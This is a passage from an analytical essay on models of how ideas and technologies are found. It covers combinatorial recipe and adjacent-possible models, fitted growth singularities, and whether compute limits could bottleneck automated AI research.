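Here *m* is the productivity of AI, *α* is the share of research tasks that AI performs, and *q* and *κ* are constants between 0 and 1. AI power rises with *α* until *α* reaches *κ*, then falls. The fall stands for a loss of originality as humans do less of the work. AI may favour well-explored fields with plenty of data, and firms that use similar systems may get similar suggestions.

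In their model, the best distance shrinks to zero under full automation and knowledge stops growing. This follows from the formula, because when *α* is 1 the last factor is zero, so AI power is zero however productive the AI is. With *κ* = 0.6 and *m* = 1, AI power peaks at 0.51 when AI does 60% of the tasks, then falls to 0.37 at 90%, 0.16 at 99% and zero at 100%.

The same formula gives zero when *α* is 0, which would mean that researchers without AI cannot combine distant ideas either. But Bazzichi and colleagues cite Edison, who got the idea of electric lighting for homes by combining his lamp with the gas distribution system. They define *α* only between its two extremes, so both results are limits. The limit without AI is plainly wrong, and the same kind of factor produces the limit without humans.

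The rest of the model doesn't need human researchers. In its equation for research effort, AI can supply all the effort when *α* is 1, and only the separate formula for AI power makes that effort worthless. The proof of a steady growth path also assumes that AI power stays above a certain minimum, so it doesn't cover full automation.

A small change to the formula removes the result. If AI working alone kept a fifth of the peak power, the best distance would settle at a fifth of its peak, and more productive AI would raise it again. Even with the original formula, if *q* is 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI productivity would almost make up for going from 60% to 99% automation. A fuller version of the model adds rival firms, which shorten the time an innovator can profit from a monopoly and so make risky, distant combinations less attractive. But according to a footnote in the paper, the best distance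 is never zero, even when rivals innovate extremely often.

Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that fits a decline in originality at high levels of automation. In drug research, for instance, AI has helped most with drugs of medium novelty. But this evidence comes from research in which people still take part, so it can't show that originality vanishes without them.

### The best of many recipes

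Weitzman's model counts useful ideas but doesn't measure how useful each one is. The light bulb mattered because it was better than the candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore gives each combination, or recipe, a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution. People use only the best recipe they have found. Each of *N* ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, so there are 2^*N* recipes. Thirty ingredients make about a billion recipes, and forty about a trillion.

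The best of *K* recipes has roughly the productivity that one recipe in *K* exceeds, as with Kortum's draws. Suppose that the chance of exceeding *x* is e^(−*x*/*μ*), which is an exponential tail. Setting *K* × e^(−*x*/*μ*) equal to 1 and solving for *x* gives

best of *K* recipes ≈ *μ* × ln *K*

Jones proves a more exact statement for any continuous distribution of recipe quality. As the number of recipes tried (*K*) grows, *K* times the chance that the next recipe beats the best so far converges to a fixed distribution with a mean of one. The shape of the quality distribution's tail then determines how fast the best recipe improves.

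For a Pareto tail, the best of *K* recipes is about *K*^(1/*k*). The following table uses *k* = 2 for the Pareto tail and chooses *μ* so that both tails give 10 after 100 recipes:

| Recipes tried | Best recipe, Pareto tail | Best recipe, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 40 |

Under the Pareto tail, trying a hundred times as many recipes makes the best one ten times better. Under the exponential tail, it adds 10 points, whether the best recipe starts at 10 points or 1,000. So if the number of recipes tried grows exponentially, productivity grows exponentially under the Pareto tail. Under the exponential tail, productivity rises linearly, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

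The number of combinations can grow fast enough to make up for the thin tail. If researchers evaluate all 2^*N* recipes, ln *K* is 0.69 × *N*, and the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. In the table's units, 100 ingredients make about 10³⁰ recipes, and the best one scores about 150. Doubling the ingredients to 200 raises the number of recipes to about 10⁶⁰ but only doubles the best score, to about 300. If the number of ingredients grows 3% a year, so does productivity.

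This balance depends on the tail of the distribution. Jones works out what happens with other distributions when the number of ingredients grows exponentially. With a normal distribution, whose tail is thinner, productivity's growth rate is half that of the number of ingredients. With a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is thinner still, productivity rises only linearly. With a lognormal distribution, whose tail is thicker than an exponential one, growth accelerates. With a Pareto distribution, growth is explosive, and at *k* = 2, going from 100 ingredients to 200 would make the best recipe about 10¹⁵ times better.

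Researchers must also keep adding ingredients, which they do in Jones's model at the rate *a* × *R*^*λ* × *N*^*φ*, where *R* is the number of researchers, *N* is the number of ingredients, *a* is a constant and *φ* is below 1. If the productivity of recipes has an exponential tail, overall productivity is proportional to *N*, so it follows Jones's earlier law with *β* = 1 − *φ*. If the number of researchers stops growing, productivity growth slows toward zero, even though every new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Total effort and productivity therefore cannot be used to distinguish this space from a fixed pool either.

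We might learn more from the number of improvements. Under a Pareto tail, the percentage gain from each new record doesn't shrink, so a constant flow of records is enough for steady growth. Under the exponential tail in the table, a new record is on average about 2 points better. That is a gain of about 22% when the best recipe is at 10, but only 2% when it is at 100, so steady growth requires an exponentially rising flow of improvements.

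American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Kortum wanted to explain this constant number, which fits the Pareto tail. Jones points out that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which fits a thin tail. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, though, since inventors may also file more of them for legal or commercial reasons.

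### The cost of searching a vast space

Jones's model leaves out most of the cost of testing. Going from 30 ingredients to 31 adds a billion recipes, and going from 40 to 41 adds a trillion. With *φ* at zero, researchers need the same effort for either step. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* interprets this as a two-stage search in which researchers sort through all the possibilities for free, then spend money only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work similarly, writing that useless combinations never came to mind. But no one can consider every combination, and the free sorting may fail once there are too many.

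If every test costs money, as in Weitzman's model, the budget limits how fast the number of recipes tried can grow. Under the exponential tail in the table, raising the best score from 10 to 20 takes 100 times as many tests, from 20 to 40 takes 10,000 times as many, and from 40 to 80 takes 100 million times as many. Under the Pareto tail, each doubling takes only four times as many. Under a normal distribution, the number of tests needed grows even faster than under an exponential one. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, about one attempt in six beats a score of 1, but beating a score of 5 takes more than three million attempts on average.

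Jones also treats the recipes as independent draws, whereas real recipes resemble each other. Adding a useless ingredient to a good recipe may hardly change it, so 2^*N* recipes may offer far fewer than 2^*N* separate chances of success. But the resemblance also helps researchers search, because they can learn something about similar recipes by testing one.

A vast space of combinations therefore does not by itself imply fast progress. The value of the combinations matters as much as their number, and it also determines the benefit of better prediction. Suppose a tool could discard 99 of every 100 candidates, using no compute and never losing the best one. Each test would then cover as much of the space as 100 tests did before. Under the Pareto tail with *k* = 2, the best technique would become ten times better. Under the exponential tail, it would gain 10 points, which would double a technique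 that scores 10 but improve one that scores 100 by only 10%.

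## A space of ideas that grows as it is explored

In Weitzman's and Jones's models, anyone who knew the ingredients could list every possible combination before testing any. The biologist Stuart Kauffman doubts that real innovation works from such a list. He calls the set of things that could come next the adjacent possible. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, describe it as everything one step away from what already exists. Each new thing can enlarge the set by bringing things that were two steps away within one step. For example, faster connections made it possible to share videos online, which nobody could do at 14.4 kilobits a second.

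In physics, the set of possible states normally stays the same. A physicist can specify every possible arrangement of the particles in a box of gas before observing it. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Biocosmology*, argue that living things are different. Their example is a fish that evolves a swim bladder. A bacterium can then live in the bladder, and natural selection starts to favour it there. Nobody listing what a swim bladder does for a fish would have included housing bacteria. People also find unforeseen uses for inventions, so a list of all combinations of parts would not be a list of all useful inventions.

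A reductionist could reply that the laws of physics already permit every arrangement of atoms, so the whole space was there from the start. Cortês and colleagues hold a range of views on reductionism. The dispute makes little difference to forecasting, because nobody can list all the ideas in the space and so nobody can measure how much of the pool is left.

### An equation for the adjacent possible

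It is still possible to count new things without naming them. The equation of the theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP, does this:

*M*(*t*+1) = *M*(*t*) × (1 − *μ*) + Σ *α_i* × C(*M*(*t*), *i*)

*M*(*t*) is the number of items at step *t*, which might be tools, species or ideas. The extinction rate *μ* is the share of items that disappears at each step, as harness shops did after the invention of the car. C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items out of *M*. For example, four items make six pairs, four triples and one set of four. The coefficient *α_i* is the chance that a given set of *i* items yields something new in one step, and it usually falls as *i* rises. The sum covers sets of every size, starting with pairs. In versions that let people improve one thing on its own, it starts with single items.

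In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) start with the extreme case in which every combination of items works and nothing disappears. Two items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. The next number has more than 10³⁷ digits.

With a lower success rate, growth starts with a long slow phase. If every *α_i* is 0.01, the equation at first adds only a hundredth of an item per step, because two items make only one combination. Fractions of an item are best read as averages. The total takes about 52 steps to reach three items, another 16 to reach four, six or seven more to reach five, and only three more to reach six. At eight items there are 247 combinations, which add about 2.5 items per step, and at 16 items there are 65,519, which add 655. Under the same equation throughout, the total stays below six for nearly all of the first 85 steps, then passes ten billion at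 around step 85.

Cortês and colleagues explain that the explosion has to come because a new item can replace an old one in any combination, so each addition at least doubles the number of combinations. At the initial rate, the third item would take 100 steps. The fourth would then take at most 50, the fifth at most 25 and so on, for a total of no more than 200 steps. In the simulation, the explosion comes sooner because growth also speeds up between one whole item and the next.

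Making combinations harder only postpones the explosion. If pairs succeed one time in 10, triples one time in 100 and so on, it takes 18 steps to get from two items to the explosion. It takes 144 steps if each extra ingredient cuts the chance of success a hundredfold instead of tenfold, and 1,392 steps if the cut is a thousandfold.

Steady exponential growth can turn into an explosion with almost no warning. In another version of the equation, 1% of items lead to an improved item at each step, while combinations succeed only once in a million tries. The number of items grows 1% a step until there are about 17, then explodes at around step 210. A long record of exponential growth therefore doesn't rule out the equation, but it doesn't favor it over an ordinary exponential either.

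### The hyperbolic limit

The equation moves in steps, whereas most historical data are treated as continuous. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, let the time step shrink towards zero. If only pairs combine, *N* items make about *N*²/2 pairs, so

d*N*/d*t* = *γN*², and therefore *N* = 1/(*γ*(*t*\* − *t*))

Here *γ* combines the success rate with the factor of one half, and *t*\* is a date that depends on *γ* and the starting number. The curve is a hyperbola, so *N* doubles every time the time left until *t*\* halves. For example, 1,000 items forty years before *t*\* become 2,000 at twenty years and 4,000 at ten. At *t*\* the formula gives infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity.

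If items can combine in sets of any size, the hyperbola describes the rate at which new items appear rather than their total. Each halving of the time left before that rate becomes infinite then adds the same number of items to the total.

Bellina and colleagues warn against reading much into *t*\*. The original equation gives a finite number at every step, however large, so the infinity comes from the continuous approximation. They also point out that the models contain no outside limits such as scarce resources, so *t*\* does not predict when growth will reach such a limit.

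### An urn that gains new colours

Tria and colleagues model the adjacent possible with an urn instead of counting combinations. The urn holds balls of different colours, which stand for words, songs or inventions. At each step they draw a ball at random, record its colour and put it back with *ρ* more balls of the same colour, because people tend to reuse what they know. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add *ν* + 1 balls in colours new to the urn, which represent the possibilities that the novelty opens up.

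After *t* draws that have produced *D* distinct colours, the chance that the next draw is new is

(*N*₀ + *νD*) / (*N*₀ + (*ν* + 1)*D* + *ρt*)

where *N*₀ is the number of balls at the start. The top line counts the colours nobody has drawn yet. It rises by *ν* with each novelty, because *ν* + 1 colours enter and the drawn one stops being new. The bottom line counts all the balls. Over many draws, the balance between *ν* and *ρ* leads to one of three patterns. In a record of inventions, a draw might be a patent and a colour the technology it uses.

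| Condition | Distinct items grow in proportion to | Share of patents that introduce a new technology |
|---|---|---|
| *ν* < *ρ* | *t*^(*ν*/*ρ*) | keeps falling as a power of *t* |
| *ν* = *ρ* | *t*/ln *t* | falls very slowly |
| *ν* > *ρ* | *t* | settles at (*ν* − *ρ*)/(*ν* + 1) |

With *ν* = 2 and *ρ* = 4, a hundred times as many patents contain only ten times as many technologies. With *ν* = *ρ*, the share of patents that introduce something new roughly halves between the ten-thousandth patent and the hundred-millionth. With *ν* = 10 and *ρ* = 4, that share stays at 55% indefinitely. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) adds the case *ν* = 0, in which each novelty only replaces itself and the number of distinct items grows as the logarithm of *t*.

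None of these patterns is an explosion, because each draw produces at most one novelty. Progress per year depends on how many draws people make, much as it depends on testing capacity in Weitzman's model. If the total number of draws tripled every year, the number of distinct items drawn from an urn with *ν* = 2 and *ρ* = 4 would grow 1.7-fold each year. With a constant number of draws a year, the number of distinct items would grow with the square root of time. The number of undrawn colours keeps growing, but copies of familiar colours accumulate faster. The space of ideas can therefore grow without end while new ideas become rarer, so a falling rate of novelty is not evidence that a fixed pool is being exhausted.

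Tria and colleagues compared the urn with records of words in books, music listening, Wikipedia edits and the tags that users of the site del.icio.us attached to web pages. In all four, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the length of the record, a pattern known as Heaps' law. The exponents in the 2013 preprint run from 0.45 for words to 0.78 for tags, so ten times as much text contains 2.8 times as many different words, and ten times as much tagging contains six times as many different tags. Related items also appeared closer together in the real records than in shuffled ones, as one would expect if one novelty leads to another. The simple urn doesn't reproduce this clustering, so they added a version in which balls belong to themes and drawing one ball makes others from its theme more likely to follow.

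Random sampling from a fixed space can also produce Heaps' law. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018) show in *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* that this happens if the space is infinite and some items are much more common than others in the right way. They also show that an urn with a finite set of colours eventually runs out of new ones, which doesn't match the records. They reject random sampling from an infinite set partly because real texts vary too much. Under random sampling, the spread in the number of different words should rise with the square root of the average, but in real texts it rises nearly in proportion to the average. The expanding urn reproduces this near-proportional rise when *ν* is below *ρ*, according to *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025).

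This is evidence against the simplest kind of fixed pool, but not against every kind. Two of the four records concern things that were new only to the person who met them. The songs existed before the listeners found them, yet they produced the same statistics as newly created Wikipedia pages. Tria and colleagues conclude that personal novelties and true innovations follow the same dynamics. But if exploring an existing catalogue produces the same statistics as creating new things, those statistics can't show whether the catalogue is growing. The urn model also describes the effects of new possibilities but not where they come from, which leaves recombination in what Tria and colleagues call a "black box".

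### Fits to goods, patents and GDP

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses the TAP equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. World output per person fluctuated between about 450 and 700 dollars, at 1990 prices, until the nineteenth century. It reached about 870 dollars by 1870 and over 7,600 by 2008. Koppl and colleagues argue that this takeoff needed no special cause, such as the English institutions, Protestantism or slow spread of useful traits that others have credited. In their account, people had been modifying and combining goods with the same chance of success for hundreds of thousands of years, and a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere.

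They made output proportional to the number of types of goods, *M*, added capital and labour in the usual way, and chose parameters that fit world GDP from AD 1 to 2015 reasonably well. But they took population from historical estimates rather than from the model, and population also grew explosively late in that period. It is also unclear what *M* counts. Their simulations start with 50 or 88 types of goods in AD 1, whereas Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) suggest in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of tools 3,000 years earlier. *M* is better understood as an index of technology whose rapid growth happens to coincide with that of GDP.

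Steel and colleagues point out that GDP per person has the same late upturn, so population growth can't be the whole explanation. They concede that a model without any combining would fit if the rate of innovation had simply risen over one or two centuries because of mass production, transport and computing. GDP is also a coarse measure of technology. For example, oil exports greatly raise the GDP of Middle Eastern countries but rely on relatively simple methods.

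A count of items also doesn't measure how useful they are. Koppl and colleagues try to avoid this problem by counting only goods that add value, reasoning that people would not keep making the others. Every item is then useful by definition, but a slightly better button still counts as much as the steam engine. In Jones's model, where only the best recipe matters, an explosion in the number of recipes could bring quite ordinary progress if their quality has an exponential tail.

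In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) examined how the number of American patents granted each year from 1835 to 2010 depended on the total already granted. During the industrial revolution, the yearly number rose in proportion to the total, which makes growth exponential. For most of the time until about 1990, it rose only with the square root of the total. In the last part of the record, it rose with roughly the square, as expected if inventors combine pairs of existing inventions. A hyperbola fitted to the years after 1980 put the singularity, the point where the curve becomes infinite, in 2027. Solé and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of years is difficult and that changes in patent office policy affect the numbers.

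Bellina and colleagues studied American patents over a longer period and found exponential growth since 1900, with no singularity. They explain this by treating patents as combinations of the codes that the patent office uses to classify technologies. The number of codes grew only linearly until 1980, but if the number of possible combinations is exponential in the number of codes, patents should still grow exponentially over time. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and the model implied about 821 new patents for each new code. Patents grew mostly by combining known technologies, while the set of basic technologies expanded much more slowly.

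The singularities fitted to other records disagree as well:

| Record | Fitted singularity |
|---|---|
| World population, AD 1–1958 | 2026 |
| World population, 1000–2020 | 2084 |
| World GDP, 700–2018 | 2048 |
| 27 milestones from the first stars to the internet | 2058 |
| 20 transitions from the origin of life to the end of the Cold War | 2016 |

The first date comes from a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, which put the population singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth started to slow by about 1970, well before reaching the pace their model predicted. The other dates come from Bellina and colleagues, who consider reliable estimates almost impossible because the result depends so much on where the data end. They calculate that Charlemagne would have expected the singularity to be 300 years away, and Napoleon 30.

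They derive the hyperbolic population curve from pairs of people having children, with no ideas involved, which shows how little we can infer about the curve's cause from its shape. Another problem is that historians choose the milestones, and recent events may seem more important than equally large steps in the distant past, which would make history appear to accelerate even if it didn't.

### Variants without an explosion

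In the original equation, testing uses no resources, however many combinations there are, and a failed combination can always be tried again. The example that began with two items had only one pair to try, and the third item appeared because people kept trying it. If they could have tried it only once, there would have been a 99% chance of never getting a third item. Retrying makes sense if circumstances change between attempts, but the equation doesn't include any such change.

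With extinction, the number of items still explodes or else falls to zero, rather than growing steadily. In the two-item example, the critical extinction rate is 0.5% per step. Above that rate, all items eventually disappear. Below it, the number still explodes, after 167 steps at a rate of 0.4% and after 504 steps at 0.499%. Steel and colleagues studied a version with chance events and proved that the number of items always either explodes or falls to zero. In their ten runs with ten initial items and an extinction rate of 1%, the number exploded seven times and fell to zero three times.

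Ageing can prevent explosive growth. Solé and colleagues assume that an invention becomes less likely to enter new combinations as newer inventions appear. If its usefulness falls as a power of the number of newer inventions, with an exponent *g* below 1, a stock of *N* inventions is equivalent to only about *N*^(1−*g*) fresh ones. Pairs then yield new inventions in proportion to *N*^(2(1−*g*)). Growth is explosive if *g* is below 0.5, exponential at 0.5 and slower than exponential above it. Values of 0.5, 0.75 and zero would reproduce the three phases of the patent record in turn, though only if inventions had aged at a different pace in each phase.

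If usefulness falls exponentially instead, growth always becomes linear eventually, because only a constant number of recent inventions remain in use and the number of pairs they make is therefore constant too. Solé and colleagues compare the obsolete inventions to a black hole at the centre of an expanding universe. This result depends on newer inventions pushing out older ones. If a fixed share disappeared every year, as with extinction, a fast enough burst of invention could still exceed the losses.

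*Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) limits growth by capping the number of items and by making innovation use up resources that renew at a certain rate. When the resources renew quickly, the number of items rises slowly, takes off and then levels out. When they renew more slowly, innovation repeatedly exhausts them, falls back and recovers. When they renew more slowly still, innovation collapses. The parameters illustrate these outcomes rather than describe any real economy, but they show that the same combining process can develop very differently depending on how fast its resources renew.

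### Evidence that would count against these models

The TAP equation can fit almost any rising curve if researchers are free to choose the values for success rates, ageing and extinction, so a good fit is weak support for it. A fairer test would set these values beforehand. Researchers could, for example, estimate ageing from the age of the inventions that new patents cite, and then forecast a part of the record they had not used.

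The unmodified equation predicts that, in a field with constant research effort, the number of new items per year will rise as the stock grows. If that number stayed flat or fell, the equation would be wrong for that field. The linear growth of patent codes until 1980 already counts against it for basic technologies. Urn models make a weaker prediction, since they allow novelties to become rarer. It would count against them if the number of distinct items levelled off while people kept trying, or if novelties were no more clustered than in a shuffled record.

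The histories of individual inventions could test Kauffman's idea more directly. If discoveries open up new possibilities, many inventions should appear soon after their last missing ingredient. If most could have been made decades earlier from ingredients already available, progress was limited by the difficulty of finding them, as it would be with a fixed pool. Historians would have to identify the ingredients correctly, and the last to arrive was sometimes a faster machine rather than an idea.

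## How computing power could limit which ideas are found

A faster machine can be the last thing an invention needs. Researchers may need it to run the tests or to see that an idea works when smaller machines could not show this, or the idea may be worth using only on that machine. In AI research, a compute gate is any limit that the amount of compute places on which ideas researchers can test, notice or use.

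The testing gate depends on total experiment compute. A laboratory with twice as much can try twice as many ideas in experiments of a given size. The visibility gate depends on the size of the largest experiment. Some ideas do nothing for a small model, or harm it, so researchers who can train only small models will discard them. The payoff gate depends on the size of the final training run. Researchers may know that an idea works and still gain nothing from it, because it saves compute only in runs larger than they can carry out.

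A freeze on experiment compute would further limit how many ideas researchers can test. A cap on the size of any single run would make it harder to discover ideas that help mainly at large scale, and would prevent researchers from getting their full benefit. Researchers can sometimes still identify such ideas by training small models of several sizes. If a method's advantage grows with model size, they can extrapolate to runs above the cap, though they can't yet use the method at that scale.

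### Researchers and experiments as inputs

Jones's law lumps everything that goes into research together as effort, *E*. To study the testing gate, economists split effort into researchers, *L*, and experiment compute, *K*. They usually combine the two with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*E* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), instead. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use *σ*% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1, so enough careful thought can make up for missing experiments, and complements when *σ* is below 1, where *ρ* is negative.

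When compute (*K*) and research labour (*L*) are complements, the scarce input limits research effort. If *ρ* is negative and *K* stays at 1, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero as *L* grows without limit, and effort approaches *γ*^(1/*ρ*). The following table shows how many times faster algorithms would improve if research labour rose while compute stayed constant, with *γ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1. Labour can include AI systems that do research.

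| Increase in research labour | *ρ* = −0.4 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The table shows only the immediate effect. *Modeling a Constant-Compute Automated AI R&D Process* points out that *E* describes how inputs combine within one period, so it has to go inside something like Jones's law to describe progress over time. Under that law, effort stays below the ceiling while each efficiency gain makes the next one harder, so with a positive *β* progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

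### Two conflicting estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to check whether the laboratories used more research compute per employee when wages rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, suggesting that compute and researchers were strong substitutes.

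They then changed the definition of an experiment. As the largest models grow, a test on a model of constant size may become less informative about them. So Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run:

number of experiments = *x* × *K*/*T*

Here *T* is the laboratory's training compute and *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, *x* is 1,000. With this definition, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, researchers and near-frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding such experiments would achieve nothing.

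Both estimates come from the same spending data. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because the largest runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If compute is measured by the cost of those experiments, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

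| Data | *σ*, research compute | *σ*, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar. But the 0.89 in the last row (a *ρ* of about −0.12) is below 1, so with those prices even raw compute is a weak complement to labour.

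The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year data on research compute, so they relied on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute in every laboratory and every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of their regression, which then tests only whether laboratories with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were relatively high. They hardly did, but this may reflect how fast-growing companies hire more than whether thought can replace experiments. The one-third share is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year, unless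 the two figures define training differently.

If the raw-compute estimate described research correctly, accounting for training compute should not have changed *σ*, but it changed *σ* greatly. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute teams get, then compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

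Whitfill and Wu show that if *σ* is below 1 and experiment compute is constant, algorithmic progress can keep accelerating only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. But if *β* were negative, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which they find implausible. If *σ* is above 1, AI researchers could make progress accelerate as long as the return to research, *r*, is above 1.

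Some forecasts leave out the compute needed to test ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with constant compute and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, and that the model does not cover shortages of experiment or training compute. The 49% therefore applies when AI researchers always have enough of both.

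### Whether experiments get cheaper

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers limited compute the best objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without new hardware, but he does not find it convincing. He is responding to an argument from Epoch AI, which took a substitution parameter (*ρ*) of −0.4 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and compute are weighted equally, that value limits the acceleration to less than sixfold.

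Davidson's central reply is that research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the supply of experiments grows even if the supply of chips does not. A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments matter. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest training run equally.

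Davidson has two responses to this. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which would mean a rising *x* in Whitfill and Wu's formula. Second, near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

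The growth rates support the premise. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, so the number of frontier-sized runs the world's chips could carry out falls by between 18% and 34% a year. A leading laboratory might still have kept its own number of runs steady by buying chips faster than everyone else. Measured efficiency could also have kept rising as models grew, even while researchers ran fewer informative experiments, if existing methods save more compute in larger runs (the payoff gate). The record of continued progress is therefore good evidence against perfect complements only if algorithmic gains do not depend much on scale.

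Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. In the data behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, but automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. Factories change how many workers they employ, but those workers do not become much smarter or think much faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Estimates over longer periods also put *ρ* closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever input is plentiful.

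Another of Davidson's reasons is that the ceilings seem too low. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of its software, so a ceiling below tenfold seems implausible. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Davidson's best guess for *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0. In the table of ceilings, the results at the two ends of that range differ threefold after a thousandfold rise in labour and sixteenfold after a 100,000-fold rise, so a compute bottleneck might matter little early on and a great deal later.

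Laboratories with little compute might copy others' findings to avoid testing ideas themselves, but copying evidently doesn't remove the need for their own experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

### How much compute past ideas needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured more directly how much compute it takes to test new ideas. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute that the original papers reported for their experiments. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because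 they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once, such as ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, which used the largest system among Barnett's examples.

A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the compute used to develop a new one has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028.

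The published figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work and later tests at larger scale, so finding these ideas took more compute than the figures show. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett's count does not weight innovations by how much they improved efficiency, so losing half of them could mean losing more or less than half of the efficiency gains. If researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, the loss could compound. Thirty-six innovations make 630 pairs and 18 make 153, so a compute cap that removed half of the innovations would remove about three quarters of the pairs.

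### Ideas that look useless in small runs

The Transformer's first experiments were cheap enough for a university, but a cheap test helps only if the result shows that the idea is good. Suppose that a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of

(*T*/10¹⁸)^0.25

where *T* is the number of operations in the run. In a test with 10¹⁶ operations the gain is 0.3, which means that the old method does the same job with about a third of the compute. A laboratory that can afford only such tests will drop the idea. At 10¹⁸ operations the two methods are equally good. At 10²⁰ the gain is 3, at 10²² it is 10 and at 10²⁶ it is 100.

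*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports experiments in which advances that depend on large amounts of compute did not improve a small model or made it slightly worse, while other advances helped at every scale tested. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues infer that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering compute-dependent advances as well as from using them. There may be algorithms that nobody has adopted because they make small models worse, but such algorithms are hard to count.

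Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the ideas that become available at each level of compute as a separate pool. A new pool opens when the largest runs pass a certain size, and it contains methods that start to matter at that size. At first, few people have enough compute to search it. As more researchers gain access, they explore it more thoroughly, while the leading laboratories move on to the next pool.

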